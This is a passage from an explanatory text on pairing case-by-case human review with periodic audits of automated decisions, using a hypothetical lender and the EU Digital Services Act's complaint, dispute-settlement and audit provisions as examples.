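Some results should lead the organisation to stop using a version of the model without waiting for a test. If an update made the model refuse everyone with two bank accounts, the head of credit risk could return to the previous version or have underwriters decide applications by hand. That person needs authority to do this at once, and should not have a bonus that depends on the number of loans processed.

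Corrective action has to cover past applicants as well as future ones. Once the lender knows that the system double-counts debts, it can find the people it refused for that reason and reconsider their applications. These applicants should not have to appeal against an error that only the lender knows about.

The yearly audit checks the reviewing officers. The auditors draw cases at random from those the officers reviewed, including ones where the officer agreed with the system, and an experienced underwriter decides each case again without seeing the system's answer or the officer's. In 138 such cases, the auditors would expect to find about eight errors that officers had corrected and ten they had missed, a catch rate of about 44% on real errors. If the officers had caught 90% of the seeded errors in the same year, those errors were probably too easy to spot.

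The auditors can also check whether people acted on the results. If the random review crossed its limit twice during the year and the lender ordered only one system test, the minutes should record the reason. A poor audit result should change the next year's plan. The auditors would rely less on the officers' reviews and take a larger sample, and the lender might rewrite its routing rule or give officers more time.

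Such a loop can run smoothly even as staff change how they use the system. Erpenbach, in *Board Oversight of AI*, describes tools that stay approved and listed in the risk register after staff start using them for something else, such as a model adopted to summarise documents that is later used to rank them. Erpenbach proposes that boards periodically confirm that a system still has the role they approved. At our lender, auditors could ask how often officers now depart from the score. If the board approved it as one factor among several, and officers have followed it in every case for six months, the score now determines the decision in practice.

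### Adjusting the mix

The right balance depends on how much harm a wrong output can do, whether anyone can undo it, and how many outputs there are. If the harm would be irreversible, the output needs a check before it takes effect. If mistakes are easy to reverse, the organisation can check a sample of outputs afterwards, provided it finds and corrects mistakes quickly.

As volume grows, sampling takes less work per decision, while reviewing everything soon becomes impossible. With few decisions, sampling reveals little about the error rate. If the lender makes 40 mortgage decisions a month and a review finds no errors in them, the process that produced them could still plausibly have an error rate of 7%. But 40 files are few enough for a person to decide each one properly.

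| Use of AI | Before the output takes effect | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 40 mortgage decisions a month | A person decides every case | Yearly audit of files and reasons |
| 10,000 personal loans a month | Officers review doubtful and high-stakes cases | The full loop, with appeals |
| A million chatbot answers a month | Automated filters; staff take over hardship cases | Random samples and repeated system tests |
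| An agent that can delete customer records | Software blocks deletion until a person approves it | Audit of permissions, logs and backups |

The lender also has to stay within the rules on solely automated decisions, which are stricter in the EU than in Britain.

Green would also consider how much discretion a decision requires and how trustworthy the algorithm is. If a decision needs little discretion and the algorithm is trustworthy, Green would let the algorithm make most of the decisions, because too much human involvement could make them worse. If a decision needs a lot of discretion and the algorithm is untrustworthy, people should decide alone. In the mixed cases, people should decide by default and use the algorithm only as far as rigorous research shows that it helps. This is a useful guide, but a loan decision often needs little discretion unless the applicant has unusual circumstances,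 so a lender may need different arrangements for different applicants for the same product.

### A law that requires both checks

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) already requires both kinds of check for the largest online platforms, those with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU. These platforms use automated systems extensively to decide which posts to remove and which accounts to suspend. Under Article 20, users can complain to the platform, which must have qualified staff supervise its decisions on complaints and may not rely on automation alone. Article 21 lets users take a dispute to a certified outside body. Under Article 37, the platform must pay for an independent audit of its compliance at least once a year.

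Reviews prompted by complaints often change the result. The European Commission says platforms have reversed 30% of the 165 million moderation decisions that users appealed internally. In the first half of 2025, outside bodies handled more than 1,800 disputes about Facebook, Instagram and TikTok, and overturned the platform's decision in 52% of the cases they closed.

Appeals Centre Europe, one of these bodies, publishes enough detail to show what such percentages mean. Its *Transparency Report* (2026) covers 10,285 decisions between April 2025 and March 2026. In 7,378 of them (72%), the platform never supplied the content, so the centre decided for the user by default. It reviewed the content in the other 2,907 and disagreed with the platform in 59% of those. Counting the default decisions as reversals would raise the rate to 88%, but default decisions do not show whether the platform was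 right.

The rates also vary with the kind of dispute. Appeals Centre Europe disagreed with 52% of the removals it reviewed and 63% of the decisions to leave content up. It disagreed with 70% of the decisions to leave up reported hate speech.

These percentages show that a platform's own review leaves many mistakes in place, at least in the cases that users pursue. As with appeals at the lender, none of them is an error rate for the whole system. Outside bodies see only a tiny fraction of the more than 100 million internal appeals that platforms have rejected.

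A successful dispute may also change nothing, because the rulings are not binding. Eder, Russo and colleagues (2026), in *State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement*, report figures from User Rights, a Berlin dispute body where some of them work. By its measure, the final result matched its recommendation in nearly 90% of TikTok cases but only about 13% of those involving Meta's platforms. Users can also have trouble reaching a ruling. The German non-profit HateAid (2025) describes complaints with incomplete replies and no reference number, and some cases where the platform had no internal complaint procedure.

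### What the platforms' auditors found

The audits examine the systems behind these decisions. In *Beyond Self-Reporting*, Zornetta (2026) analyses the first-round reports on 19 services and compares the auditors to people who check how a bank monitors suspicious payments but don't review each payment. Zornetta found significant discrepancies in how platforms complied with the law that now requires them to publish information.

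Compact's *Navigating the next phase of the Digital Services Act* summarises the results of the first two rounds.

| Auditors' conclusions on individual obligations | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | 72% | 79% |
| Positive with comments | 17% | 15% |
| Negative | 11% | 6% |

In the second round, 19 platforms received a negative overall opinion and only one received a fully positive one. This is because the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/436* (2024), which governs the audits, makes the overall opinion negative if any single conclusion is negative. A platform that met 47 of 50 obligations would get the same overall opinion as one that met none, so the conclusions on individual obligations are much more informative.

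According to KPMG, obligations on content moderation received the most negative conclusions in the second round of audits, and complaint handling under Article 20 was among the worst. The auditors and the dispute bodies therefore both point to a weakness in how platforms handle complaints, but they measured different things. A platform can fail an audit of complaint handling because it answers late or keeps poor records, even if most of its answers are right.

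The audits also have weaknesses. Auditors must base their criteria on the benchmarks the platform itself uses to monitor its compliance, although they may comment on those benchmarks. DSA Observatory's *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* (2025) criticises auditors for leaving unjustified gaps and being reluctant to interpret the law. Platforms also choose and pay their auditors, which creates the conflict of interest seen in Gujarat. Albert's *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* (2025) reports that after FTI Consulting gave X a relatively critical first audit, X hired a different firm instead of working towards FTI's recommendations. Replacing an auditor after one bad report can make the next one more cautious about criticising the platform, although the switch doesn't prove that X wanted a more lenient auditor.

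### Whether one check informs the other

Under the law, an audit could improve individual review in several ways, and individual review could also improve audits. An auditor who finds fault with complaint handling must recommend improvements. The platform must then publish a report that explains what it will do, or why it will not follow the recommendation. Google, for example, published such a report after its second audit. In principle, a negative conclusion about Article 20 should therefore lead to better reviews of users' complaints.

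Audits can also draw on information from disputes. Platforms must publish how many disputes went to outside bodies, how they ended and how often the platform complied, and auditors must check that such figures are free from serious errors. FTI Consulting's (2024) audit of X examined, among other obligations, those on internal complaints and outside dispute settlement.

Auditors have no explicit duty to treat a high reversal rate as a warning. The European Commission requires them to test compliance with an obligation when they have reasonable doubts about the platform's information. It lists outside signals that should raise such doubts, including reports by the European Board for Digital Services, a group of national regulators, but the list does not mention rulings by dispute bodies. The list is not exhaustive, so an auditor could still use the rulings. Appeals Centre Europe has also contributed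 to the Board's work on systemic risks, so its findings could reach auditors indirectly.

The same regulation distinguishes between inherent, control and detection risk and requires auditors to choose their tests according to the strength of a platform's controls. It sets no numerical target and leaves the sample size to the auditor, who must justify it. If a dispute body overturns 70% of a platform's decisions on reported hate speech, the auditor has reason to trust the platform's controls less and take a larger sample of its hate speech decisions.

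Eder and colleagues suggest that platforms could use the rulings directly to adjust the thresholds of their automated systems and retrain their moderators. This would resemble the lender's disagreement log. They say this potential benefit depends on cooperation, but the evidence so far suggests that much of the information never arrives. Among User Rights' decisions on restricted content where the platform should have supplied the material, 66% were based on missing information. A platform cannot learn from a ruling made without the content whether its rule, its software or its moderator was wrong.

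The DSA formally connects the two checks, but only loosely in practice. Auditors could strengthen the connection by drawing a random sample of complaints that a platform rejected and having independent reviewers decide them again. This would let auditors estimate what share of all rejected complaints the platform decided wrongly. Dispute bodies cannot measure this because they see only the cases users choose to bring. Auditors could then add extra cases from the policy areas where dispute bodies most often disagree with the platform.

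The two checks could first be combined for disputes about suspended accounts. More than 5,000 eligible disputes about suspensions have reached Appeals Centre Europe, but platforms have supplied the content in fewer than 150. In some cases, platforms say they cannot find it. A dispute body cannot check this from outside, but platforms must give their auditors access to their data, systems and staff. An auditor could find out whether a platform deletes the content, loses track of it or has it but doesn't send it.
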